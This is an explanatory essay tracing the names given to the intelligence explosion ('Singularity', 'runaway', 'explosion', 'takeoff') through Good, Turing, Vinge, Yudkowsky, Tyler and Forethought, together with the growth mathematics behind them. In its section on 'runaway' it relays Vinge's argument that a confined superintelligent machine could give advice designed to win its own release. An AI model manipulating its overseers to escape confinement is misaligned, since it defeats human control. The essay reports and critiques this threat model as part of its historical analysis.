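# What to call the intelligence explosion: the debate over "Singularity", "runaway", "takeoff" and other names

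## The process and the four things a name can say about it

The intelligence explosion is an expected process in which machines design better machines, those machines design better ones still, and human intelligence falls far behind. The statistician I. J. Good gave it this name in 1965. Since then other writers have called the same process, or some part of it, the Singularity, a runaway, a surge, a takeoff or foom. Many of them have also criticized each other's names at length, for sounding frightening or religious, misdescribing its mathematics, or meaning nothing in particular. Often, though, people who disagreed about a name had different features of the process in mind.

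The process begins when people build a machine that is as good as they are at designing machines. They set it to work on its successor, and because it is fast, or because they can run many copies of it, the successor turns out to be a better designer. The successor then does the same, and the cycle repeats. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that a machine more intelligent than any person can design a machine more intelligent than any that people could design. If people designed the first machine, then it can design something more intelligent than itself, and so can each machine after it. The argument assumes that one can compare intelligence across systems, and that each machine does what it is able to do. Chalmers uses "defeaters" for whatever would stop a machine from doing so, such as a disaster, a lack of interest in building the next machine, or somebody's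 decision to prevent it.

"Designing a better machine" covers several jobs. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes between improving software, improving chip technology and producing more chips, each with its own feedback loop. Training a new AI model takes less time than building a chip factory, so the software loop has the shortest delays. An explosion might need only the software loop, or it might need all three.

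### Who argued about it

Mathematicians were among the first to discuss the idea. Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann talked about something like it in the 1950s, Good followed, and Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and wrote science fiction, gave "Singularity" its present use. Other science fiction writers also took up the subject. Academic philosophers and AI researchers mostly stayed away, which Chalmers attributes to the idea's speculative flavor, so the debate continued in popular books and on the internet. In the 1990s much of it took place on the email list of the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organization co-founded by the philosopher Max More. Transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who had posted on this list, known as the Extropians list, as a teenager, later founded his own list,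 SL4, where members used the vocabulary of takeoff in the early 2000s. (SL4 stands for "shock level four", the top of his scale for how startling an idea about the future is.) His *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) proposed an institution to bring the Singularity about, and the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000. The institute's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010) gave a more cautious aim, to make the consequences of an intelligence explosion good rather than bad. The organization is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

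### Feedback, speed, greater minds and the limit of prediction

A name for the process can describe four things about it. "Intelligence explosion" mainly describes the mechanism, which is positive feedback: better designers are both the output of the process and its input. "Takeoff" mainly describes change becoming very fast, either suddenly (a "hard" takeoff) or gradually (a "soft" one). "Superintelligence" refers to the arrival of minds greater than human ones, and "prediction horizon" to the point beyond which present observers can't predict anything useful.

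Writers have used "Singularity" for all four and more. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg (2009) found nine meanings of the term in the literature. One is accelerating change, and another is the inflexion point, when change stops accelerating and begins to slow, so the word has named both a process and its end.

Some of the four claims can be true of a process while others are false. Sandberg gives a simple example that he calls linear takeover, in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence grows along a straight line, Y(t) = a + bt. Suppose people stand at 100 on some scale, and machines start at 10 and gain 2 points a year. The machines draw level after 45 years and then pass people, without any feedback or acceleration. "Superintelligence" would be a correct name for what had happened but "explosion" would not, though people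 watching might still experience it as one. Sandberg, who takes the idea from Yudkowsky, suggests that people are poor at telling apart degrees of intelligence far below their own, so they would notice little for decades and then see machines cross the whole human range within a few years.

The economist Robin Hanson's model, also in Sandberg's review, has roughly the opposite features. Machines become cheap enough to replace human workers. Because factories can build them to meet demand, while people have to grow up first, the economy comes to double in months instead of years. But the machines do not have to be smarter than the workers they replace, and Hanson does not assume that the faster economy speeds up technology.

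Some combinations are contradictory as well as loose. In an essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Yudkowsky sorted talk of the Singularity into three schools, which he named accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. The mild versions of the three support one another, but the strong versions conflict. For example, someone might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That person has denied both that such minds make the future unpredictable and that they would make progress run faster than the old curve. Anyone who uses "Singularity" for all three may be holding claims that cannot all be true.

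### Growth that reaches infinity and growth that does not

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for instance by going to infinity. Whether the word suits the process depends on how strong the feedback is.

Let x be the thing that grows: computing speed, say, or knowledge. The simplest feedback makes its rate of growth proportional to its present size:

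dx/dt = kx

The solution is exponential growth, x(t) = x₀e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting value. The doubling time is always ln 2/k, so no point on the curve is special. Although x becomes enormous, it has a finite value at every date.

Now make the feedback a little stronger:

dx/dt = kx^(1+a), with a > 0

Each doubling now takes less time than the one before, by a factor of 2^a. For a = 1, dividing both sides by x² and integrating gives 1/x₀ − 1/x = kt, and therefore

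x(t) = x₀ / (1 − kx₀t)

As t approaches the date 1/(kx₀), the denominator approaches zero and x grows without bound. This is hyperbolic growth, and that date is a singularity in the strict sense. Any positive a also produces a singularity, at t = 1/(akx₀^a), though it may be far off if a is very small.

Growth can be faster than exponential and still never reach infinity. Sandberg gives two equations that show the difference. If dx/dt = (1 + log x)x and x starts at 1, the solution is exp(e^t − 1), a "double exponential" that is finite at every date. If the logarithm is squared, the solution becomes exp(tan t), which reaches infinity at t = π/2. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book did much to spread the word Singularity, argued for a double exponential, which has no mathematical singularity. He tentatively ruled out anything faster because he thought infinite information was too unlikely.

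Hyperbolic curves have also been used outside AI, to model human population. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot predicted in *Doomsday* that population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, they had fitted the second equation to twenty-four historical estimates, and the best fit had an *a* of about 1. Population stopped following the curve after 1970, and the date has now passed.

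Sandberg argues that a growth model can describe the present and the near future well even if it gives an infinity at some later date. He describes economists who reject any such model because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible, and he thinks this standard is too strict. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity both contain singularities, and physicists read these as marking where the theory stops applying. In a growth model, the infinity probably means that some factor the model left out will take over before growth becomes infinite. Sandberg also complains that people who hear "singularity" assume that someone is predicting an infinite quantity and dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Of the nine meanings he lists for the word, infinite progress is the one that few people, if any, find plausible.

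### The halving intervals

One small example comes up repeatedly in these arguments. Chalmers quotes it from Yudkowsky. Computing speed doubles with every two years of research. Once AIs as capable as people do the research, their speed doubles after two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one calendar year, the next takes six months, the next three. The intervals add up to a finite sum:

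2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

An endless series of doublings fits into four years. This is hyperbolic growth again. At the moment of each doubling the speed equals 4/(4 − t), which is the solution above with a = 1, x₀ = 1 and k = 1/4. (If the researchers gained from every small improvement at once, without waiting for a full doubling, the infinity would come sooner, after 2/ln 2 or about 2.9 years.)

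Chalmers dates the passage to 1996 and misstates the essay's title, "Staring into the Singularity", as "Staring at the Singularity". Yudkowsky (1996) announced the essay in *Sites*, a message to the Extropians list of 18 November that year, as an attempt to make clear how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be. The message does not mention the doublings. Yudkowsky kept revising the text, and *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* dates from May 2001, so the wording Chalmers quotes may be some years newer than the original essay. Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete and gave up its argument from hardware trends and its forecast of a singularity by 2021.

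The argument itself is older. Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had already written it as a pair of equations. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then dc/dt = Rx, because money buys colleagues, and d(ln x)/dt = Ac, because more colleagues make computing cheaper faster. Combining them gives

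dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

and the c² produces an infinity at a finite date. Solomonoff set A so that a community of constant size would double x every four years. If a year's spending at starting prices buys the equal of the whole human community (R = 1), the infinity comes after 4.62 years. Cut the spending a hundredfold and it comes after 21.51 years, less than five times as long. He did not take the infinity literally. Such results, he wrote, usually mean that the equations break down as the date approaches. For R = 0.1, where the date is about 11 years off, he thought it very likely only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold by then.

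In Yudkowsky's version, the infinity comes from the assumption that every doubling takes the same two years of work. If each doubling takes 50% more work than the last, the intervals are 2 years, 1.5, 1.125 and so on, which sum to 8 years, so growth still reaches infinity in a finite time. If each takes twice as much work as the last, the researchers' added speed only offsets the added work, so every interval is two years long and growth is exponential.

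The example also assumes that all of the work speeds up with the machines. If each generation needs one month in a chip factory, however fast the machines think, the intervals shrink toward one month and stay there. Growth is then extremely fast, but exponential. Yudkowsky came to think that the feedback among human chip designers was weak for a related reason. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* he asked how far Moore's law would shift if Intel's engineers had much slower or much faster computers on their desks. He expected a doubling time of nineteen or seventeen months instead of eighteen, because as far as he knew the engineers were not short of computing power.

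Even if both assumptions hold, physical limits would still end the series. After sixty doublings, the researchers would have about 55 trillionths of a second to design and build the next generation. Light travels 1.6 centimeters in that time, so a signal could not cross an ordinary computer. Chalmers argues more generally that relativity and quantum mechanics, or merely a finite supply of energy, rule out endless doubling. He adds that human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limits, so speed and intelligence might both go far beyond the human level before reaching them. He considers "singularity" a "not altogether inappropriate" name for such a process, even though nothing in it becomes infinite.

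## Explosion and runaway: names taken from chain reactions and feedback

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) introduced the phrase "intelligence explosion", but it is mostly about the brain. Good wanted to explain how groups of neurons hold meanings and recall memories, because he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network. The paper discusses the explosion in a few paragraphs near the beginning and mentions it again in the conclusions.

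Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design machines better than itself. Good concludes that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He adds that people would not need to invent anything after the first such machine, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

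Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. His definition compares the machine with one person at a time, but teams of people design computers, with the help of other computers. A machine could outdo each engineer at a chip company and still design worse chips than the company does. It might beat the company if it far surpassed the best engineers, or if somebody ran many copies of it, but that is a further claim. Good also needs the improvements not to shrink too quickly. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 points better than itself on some scale, the successor manages an improvement of 5 points, the next machine 2.5, and so on. Every machine then designs a better one, but none is ever more than 20 points above the first.

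Good used the phrase "intelligence explosion" against people who thought human-level AI would be pointless. The British scientist B. V. Bowden had remarked on television in August 1962 that it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could have an ultraintelligent machine for twice the money. He cited Bowden's remark as proof that highly intelligent people can overlook the "intelligence explosion".

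### How Good came to the word

Good had approached the idea several times before. Good (1951), reviewing a book on calculating machines, did not mention an explosion but wrote that a machine would probably surpass a man intellectually if it could do its own programming. It might then become "a modern oracle".

Good used the word "explosion" in a lecture for IBM in December 1958, which the company issued the following June as a report, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He imagined that somebody builds a good enough machine for, say, $100 million and uses it to design a better one. "At this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur", he wrote. He predicted that people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. He thought this might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how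 the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

Good (1962) described the steps in more detail in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the main problem was to make a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could probably then make a machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby at many times the expense, and one with that of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was constructed, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. An explosive development in science would follow, with giant strides every month in fields such as medicine. In a note he defined "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science".

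The note is only about speed. Good even allowed that if machine intelligence turned out to have a limit, specially bred men and women might bring about an explosive development instead. In the 1965 paper, intelligence explodes because machines design machines, and readers have taken "intelligence explosion" to describe that mechanism ever since.

Good cared about terminology. He complained in 1962 that analogue computers were "stupidly named" and should be called continuous computers. In his IBM lecture, he credited the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, who had devised an early neural network, first with choosing a good name for it, the "perceptron", and getting a lot of publicity. He did not defend "explosion" in this way. He put the word in quotation marks in 1959, and "intelligence explosion" in quotation marks in 1965, in both the argument and the conclusions. The marks may only show that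 he was speaking figuratively. Some of his other images were religious. He called the machines oracles and, more than once, a deus ex machina, the god whom ancient dramatists lowered onto the stage to solve everyone's problems. If he had named the process after one of these, critics who later complained that "Singularity" sounded religious would have had the same complaint about his term.

Later writers dropped the quotation marks, and many also dropped the condition about control. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his 2013 book *Our Final Invention*, Barrat points out that people quoting the passage often stop at the last invention. Without the condition, the passage reads as a promise. Barrat also restores the paper's opening sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good believed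 that people needed the machine but did not yet know how to control it. He suggested the machine might be worth a million times as much to the world as the economist J. M. Keynes, "although the sign is uncertain". Good's longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

### Turing's atomic pile

Alan Turing had already compared thinking to a chain reaction in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He was answering an objection he took from Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century writer on Charles Babbage's planned computer, that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. Perhaps, he wrote, a machine given an idea responds and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. He also compared the machine to an atomic pile, as nuclear reactors were then called. A neutron that enters a small pile from outside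 causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance very likely grows until it destroys the whole pile.

The difference comes from simple arithmetic. A neutron can split a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons, and these can split other atoms. In a small pile, too many of them escape through the surface before they hit anything. Let k be the average number of further fissions that each fission sets off. One fission then leads to k more, those lead to k², and the total is

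1 + k + k² + k³ + …

If k is less than 1, this adds up to 1/(1 − k), which is 2 for k = 0.5 and 10 for k = 0.9. If k is more than 1, the sum has no limit. With k = 1.1, a single fission has about 117 descendants in the fiftieth round and nearly 14,000 in the hundredth. The critical size is the size at which k reaches 1.

In Turing's comparison, k is the average number of ideas a mind produces in response to each idea it receives. He thought most human minds were subcritical, producing less than one, and that a smallish proportion were supercritical and might build a whole theory from a single suggestion. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical too, but did not claim that the comparison was a convincing argument.

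The same arithmetic applies to Turing's chain reaction among the ideas in one mind and Good's among machines that design machines. Suppose each improvement makes possible another one k times as large. Improvements of 10 points, then 5, then 2.5 and so on are subcritical, with k = 0.5, and they total 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20 points.

The evidence that Good took his explosion from Turing's pile is weak. The two men worked together during the Second World War at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center, and talked there about intelligent machines. Good cited Turing's article in the 1962 chapter where he wrote of an explosive development, but he did so when discussing whether a computer can think. For "explosive" he referred readers to his own 1951 review and his IBM lecture.

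That lecture does have one phrase in common with Turing. Good thought that a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was near "the critical size". If so, there would be only a very short transition between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore favored research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. But he did not cite Turing here either. Barrat finds "no straight conceptual line" from Bletchley Park to the intelligence explosion, and reports that Good, in a 1996 interview, traced his essay to his reading about neural networks. (Barrat dates IBM's request that Good evaluate the perceptron to 1960, but Good had lectured on it there in 1958.)

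Von Neumann came closer than Turing to Good's idea of machines that build better machines. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a collection of early statements about the dangers of AI, Luke Muehlhauser (writing as lukeprog, 2012) quotes lectures that von Neumann gave at the University of Illinois in December 1949 on automata that build other automata. Von Neumann said that the process degenerates below a "critical size" but "can become explosive" above it, with each automaton able to produce others more complex and more capable than itself. The lectures appeared as a book only in 1966, too late for Good to have found the word there.

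People in those years also talked about a "population explosion", a phrase *Time* magazine put on its cover in January 1960. Good expected his machines to cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, but he did not compare population growth with the growth of intelligence.

A chain reaction can be kept from ending as Turing's did. In a power station, operators keep k at 1 by moving rods that absorb neutrons, and the reaction continues steadily for months. They have time to do this because a small fraction of the neutrons emerge seconds late, which lengthens the average time between rounds of fission. If k rises to 1.001, a typical reactor's power doubles in roughly a minute, but without the late neutrons it would double in a fraction of a second.

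The time each round takes matters just as much for AI. If a laboratory's systems improve by 10% each round, they improve by 10% a year when a round takes a year, and by 214% a year when a round takes a month. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats this "generation time" as pivotal when AI helps to improve AI, and argues that earlier work neglected it. The word "explosion" doesn't specify how long a round takes, though it may lead people to assume that the time is very short.

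### Runaway

Engineers use "runaway" for unchecked positive feedback. A transistor that warms up can pass more current, which heats it further. If heat builds up faster than the casing can shed it, the transistor burns out. A better heat sink prevents this, so the same feedback may be harmless in one radio and ruinous in another. In ordinary speech, though, a runaway is a horse or a train that has got away from the person in charge of it.

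"Runaway AI" may therefore mean growth that nothing slows down or machines that nobody controls, and either can happen without the other. Machines might improve one another faster and faster and still stop whenever their owners asked. A program might copy itself across the internet against its owners' wishes without improving at all.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the essay that did most to establish "Singularity", used "runaway" in both senses. Vinge described the coming change as "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He also quoted Good's passage, including its condition about control, and commented that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" without pursuing its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Elsewhere he called an "intellectual runaway" the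 essence of the Singularity, and gave it as a reason to expect this change to come faster than any earlier technical revolution.

"Exponential" was not the best adjective for the process Vinge described, in which intelligent beings create still more intelligent ones at ever shorter intervals. That process is faster than exponential growth, and people live comfortably with plenty of exponential growth, such as the interest on a savings account.

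Nobody seems to have published a sustained objection to "runaway", but an obvious one is that it assumes the loss of control. Vinge writes "beyond any hope of control" before he argues for it later in the essay. He imagines people confining a machine that thinks a million times as fast as they do and limiting its contact with the world. Half a minute for them would be about a year for the machine, so it would have plenty of time to think of helpful advice that would also set it free. People could instead build rules into the machine's mind, but Vinge thinks that rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able, and that competition would favor more dangerous machines without such rules.

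Whether or not these arguments succeed, neither depends on feedback. Both would apply to a single very fast or very intelligent machine that never improved itself or designed another. Feedback adds speed, which would leave people less time to prepare, but that is a different problem from being unable to confine the machine. Vinge used one word for both rapid improvement and the loss of control, which made it easy to think that an argument for the first was also an argument for the second.

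The word soon turned up on the Extropians list, where Hal Finney, a programmer known for his work on encryption, explained Vinge's Singularity as "a case of runaway intelligence amplification". Finney (1996) wrote in *Re: Extropian Form Letter* that this amplification could come from artificial intelligence or from copying human minds into computers. He recalled that in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* it came largely from people joining their minds into a group.

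Finney was replying to Yudkowsky, who had sent the list an outline for a pamphlet introducing the Singularity to newcomers. "Runaway positive feedback" of intelligence amplification was the twelfth of its fifteen points, and the replacement of human society was the thirteenth. Yudkowsky wanted to call the pamphlet "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough". He said the last part was meant to distinguish the subject from "tired doomsday memes" and from religious prophecies of the end of the world. He had considered how the title would sound to strangers, but apparently had no such concern about "runaway".

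Finney found the outline plausible as a big picture, but some of his comments are reasons not to use the word "runaway". He pointed out that engineers already needed fast computers to design faster ones, so people were "in the middle of a feedback loop" in 1996. That loop had so far produced the familiar exponential progress in computing. Positive feedback alone is therefore not enough for a runaway in Vinge's sense.

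He also noted that if everyone came to think and live ten times as fast, an outsider might see ten times as much progress in a year, but the people themselves would notice no change in its pace. Similarly, the researchers in Yudkowsky's example of the halving intervals still experience two years between doublings, so only outsiders, whose thinking has not sped up, would see a runaway.

J. Storrs Hall, who wrote about nanotechnology and AI, used "runaway" in the title of a 2006 article, "Runaway Artificial Intelligence?" The word did not become a settled name for the process. Vinge and Finney both used it to explain the name "Singularity", and writers have mostly kept using it that way.

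### Tyler's defense of "explosion"

Objections to "explosion" are almost as hard to trace to anyone. The clearest one appears in *The Singularity is Nonsense*, an undated essay from 2005 or later by Tim Tyler, a writer on evolution and AI, who raises it in order to answer it. Tyler recommends replacing "singularity", which he considers an embarrassment, with Good's phrase. He then takes up the objection, without naming anyone who had made it, that explosions start suddenly and diminish over time, whereas the growth of intelligence has been accelerating gradually. He answers that explosions also "start gradually with an exponential growth process" and peter out only after an extended period.

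The more obvious complaint about "explosion" is that it suggests destruction. In the video *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, Tyler says he uses the word to mean exponential growth through a chain reaction, "the kind of explosion that occurs in nuclear bombs", and does not intend the destructive sense. He illustrates the intended meaning with a chain reaction and the rejected one with an exploding head. His definition is clear enough, but it's unlikely to reassure anyone, because most people associate nuclear bombs with destruction.

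Tyler is right about how a nuclear explosion begins. A kilogram of uranium-235 contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ atoms. If every fission set off two more, about eighty rounds would be enough to split them all. After forty rounds the reaction would have split less than a trillionth of the material, and more than 99% of the energy would come in the last seven rounds. But each round lasts about ten billionths of a second, so all eighty take less than a millionth of a second, and any human observer would call the explosion sudden even though the growth is smooth.

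The reaction ends less gradually than Tyler suggests. Its heat blows the material apart, so more neutrons escape, k falls below 1, and the chain reaction stops with some of the uranium unused. This doesn't necessarily count against the name, since physical limits would eventually end the growth of machine intelligence too.

The complaint that explosions die away depends on which quantity in the explosion corresponds to intelligence. An explosion's power rises to a peak and falls back to nothing, while the total energy released climbs steeply and then levels off. Intelligence is presumably more like the total, because machines would not become stupid again when they stopped improving. The complaint therefore applies to the rate of progress, but the word "explosion" makes it easy to imagine, wrongly, a burst after which things return to normal.

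Tyler also had a larger claim to defend, that the explosion has been going on for millions of years. He argues for it in his essay *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, which the video summarizes. He thinks Good was wrong to require an ultraintelligent machine, because an explosion needs only an intelligent system that can modify itself, and people and their machines together already form one. Nobody could design a modern processor without computers, and programs now do work that programmers once did by hand, such as translating code into machine language, rearranging it and testing it. Because machines take over these jobs a few at a time, Tyler expects no particular moment when an explosion begins.

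Good wrote in 1965 that until an ultraintelligent machine existed, people and machines working very closely together would perhaps achieve the best intellectual feats. People called this relationship "symbiotic", though he preferred "biomechanical". He expected the explosion to come later, when the machines could do the designing.

Some figures in Tyler's essay fit Good's picture better than Tyler's, because they seem to show slow growth followed by something much more abrupt. Tyler quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated that the largest nervous systems have doubled in size about every 15 million years since the Cambrian explosion, 550 million years ago, while the processing power of robot controllers doubles every year or two. At those rates, nervous systems would double about 37 times in 550 million years, and processing power that doubles every eighteen months would double as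 many times in 55 years. The comparison is loose because one rate measures size and the other measures processing power. But a single exponential process has one doubling time, and these figures give two, one about ten million times as long as the other.

A gradual handover to machines can still speed up work suddenly. Suppose that machines do their part of the work in almost no time, and that the human share falls by ten percentage points every year. When people do half the work, it goes twice as fast as when they did all of it. At 20% it goes five times as fast, and a year later, at 10%, ten times. The year after that, people no longer limit the speed at all. Tyler expects people to keep reviewing the machines' code, but less and less often, and he infers that nothing sudden will happen when they finally stop. In this example, however, most of the speed-up comes near the end, even though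 the human share falls steadily.

Tyler shows that people can call a process an explosion even if it began slowly. But if the explosion includes everything since the Cambrian, people need another name for the stage in which machines do the designing by themselves, which is the stage Good wanted to name.

There is little evidence that anyone has proposed "escalation" as a name, though it might sound milder. Forethought uses "rapidly escalating", but only to describe how AI capabilities might grow.

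### Software explosions and industrial explosions

Organizations that write for the public now use "intelligence explosion" freely. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* in March 2025. The article lists the phrase beside "singularity" and "fast takeoff" as a term for "the surpassing of human intelligence by machine intelligence". This definition is broader than Good's because it would also cover Sandberg's linear takeover, which involves no feedback. However, the article later describes AI improving itself. A group that wants to warn readers has little reason to look for a gentler phrase if this one frightens some of them.

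Forethought, a research organization, treats the explosion as something governments and companies can plan for. Its *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends spreading data centers and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, so that no small group can gain too much power. It also recommends building AI tools for collective decisions early enough that people are already using them widely when the explosion is under way.

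The phrase does not imply infinite growth. Tyler used "explosion" for exponential growth, while Forethought in 2026 focused more on growth that is faster than exponential. It argued that reaching infinity at a finite date is harder than recent economic models suggest, and that people have paid too little attention to faster-than-exponential growth that never reaches infinity. Suppose each round of improvement takes a month. The first round doubles the machines' ability, the second multiplies it by four, the third by eight, and so on. After a year the machines are 2⁷⁸, or about 3 × 10²³, times as capable as they were at the start. Each round multiplies their ability by more than the one before, but only twelve rounds fit into a year, so the result is finite.

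Knowing which parts of the process feed back into it is more useful for planning. Forethought's 2025 typology names intelligence explosions after their feedback loops. A "software intelligence explosion" has only the software loop, an "AI-technology intelligence explosion" adds the chip technology loop, and a "full-stack intelligence explosion" also adds the chip production loop.

These names are clumsier than Good's, but they give some idea of where the delays would be and who might be able to intervene. A government that controlled the supply of new chips could do a lot to slow a full-stack explosion. It would have less power over a software explosion, which could start on computers that companies already owned.

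"Explosion" has also come to be used for processes in which intelligence need not grow. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner expects AI to speed up AI research first and then to solve robotics and transform other fields of science and technology, after which "an industrial explosion would follow". Forethought took up "industrial explosion" in 2025 for growth in which AI and robots build factories, and the factories build more robots. This feedback does not require the robots to get smarter. If robots of fixed ability double their number every year by building more robots, 100 robots become 102,400 after ten years. Hanson's model, in which cheap machines replace human workers without being more intelligent than them, describes this sort of explosion but not an intelligence explosion.

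## Singularity: from von Neumann's remark to Vinge's essay

The word "singularity" came into the subject through Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, written for the American Mathematical Society, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes in how people live. He wrote that these made history seem to be nearing "some essential singularity", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

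Vernor Vinge knew that Ulam was paraphrasing von Neumann, but still wrote that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity". Von Neumann may have used the word, but the sentence is Ulam's. Just before it, Ulam put von Neumann's remark that people might lose interest in science in quotation marks, but he put none around the singularity sentence. He also did not mention who chose the word or when the two men talked. Ulam (1957) told the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer in a letter of 30 December that he had written the first draft in haste to meet a deadline.

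Either man could have thought of the phrase, because "essential singularity" is a technical term in mathematics. Near an essential singularity, a function does not settle on any value, even an infinite one, whereas 1/z goes to infinity as z approaches zero. For example, e^(1/z) grows without bound as z approaches zero from the positive side (it is about 22,000 at z = 0.1), but shrinks toward zero as z approaches from the negative side (it is about 0.00005 at z = −0.1). If Ulam meant the term literally, he was comparing the future to a point near which almost anything can happen.

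Ulam did use similar mathematics to describe forecasting on the next page. He wrote that von Neumann's knowledge of ancient history shaped his views of the future by "a sort of analytic continuation", a method of extending a function beyond the region where it is already known. This method cannot extend a function to a singularity. But "essential" also has an ordinary meaning, and mathematicians often use mathematical terms for things outside mathematics.

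Vinge thought von Neumann was apparently "still thinking of normal progress" and had not imagined the creation of superhuman minds. Ulam's sentence supports this reading, since it mentions technology and the way people live but no new kind of mind. *Can we survive technology*, von Neumann's 1955 essay for Fortune magazine, also supports it, because it describes a crisis caused by ordinary technology outgrowing the planet. The essay argues that the industrial revolution had been safe partly because it had room to spread, geographically and politically, and that this room was running out. But von Neumann had lectured in 1949 on automata that build more capable automata, so he was familiar with the idea of machines surpassing their makers. He may have discussed it with Ulam, even though Ulam's one-sentence account doesn't mention it.

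The difference mattered to Vinge because he doubted that ordinary progress would lead to a singularity. Without superhuman minds, he expected a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb. He cited *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), in which the biologist Gunther Stent predicted an end to progress, and noted that Stent had said transhuman intelligence would upset the prediction.

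### Vinge's column, novel and essay

There is no sign that Vinge took the word from Ulam. In a 2001 Locus interview, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first using "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982 and then writing about 900 words on it for Omni magazine. He said he looked for precursors about ten years later, when NASA asked him for a talk.

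In his January 1983 Omni column, Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach "a kind of singularity", as "impenetrable" as the tangled space-time in the middle of a black hole. He was partly describing a difficulty for science fiction writers, who he thought could no longer write realistically about an interstellar future. A story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. In this passage, greater intelligence is what makes the future incomprehensible to humans. The argument does not require machines to design better machines or progress to be especially fast.

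His novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) added a growth curve and feedback. The introduction to *Singularities* (2013), a book on science fiction, recounts how a few people wake after fifty million years in suspended animation and find nobody else on Earth. They consider whether aliens, ecological collapse or nuclear war caused "the Extinction". One character argues that humanity did not die out. Almost every measure of progress had grown exponentially, and by 2200 people could increase human intelligence. Since all progress depends on intelligence, they could soon achieve any goal that was free of contradictions. Fifty years later they would still have had goals, but not ones the survivors could have understood. The character calls this "a Singularity, a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied".

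The word was now capitalized, and humans rather than machines were becoming more intelligent. An exponential curve has no special point, but the character's reasoning also made it easier to mistake the Singularity for a feature of the growth curve. In the novel, exponential growth only explains how people became able to raise their own intelligence, and extrapolation fails because of what they did next.

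Many readers first met the idea in this book. The novelist Jo Walton, in Reactor's *The Singularity Problem and Non-Problem* (2008), credits Vinge with coming up with the Singularity there, and recalls being astonished to learn from an afterword that he believed in it. The blog Afflictor instead says Vinge coined the word in his 1993 essay. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* correctly names Omni as the magazine that ran his column, but dates the column to January 1993 instead of January 1983.

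The column came out in January 1983. Vinge lists it under that date in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity", and his 1993 essay cites it too. The dictionary has no earlier printed example. By Vinge's own account, then, the term dates from 1982 in speech and 1983 in print. People understandably picked later dates, because the column was harder to find than the 1993 essay. It was on a single page of a monthly magazine, and Socrates (2012) was still presenting a scan of it as a find in *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*. Vinge let anyone copy the whole 1993 essay, and readers could get it from a NASA server.

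In that essay, written for a NASA symposium in March 1993, Vinge turned the comparison into a definition, calling the Singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He described four ways to reach it: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might do so together with their users, people might work so closely with computers that the combination counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

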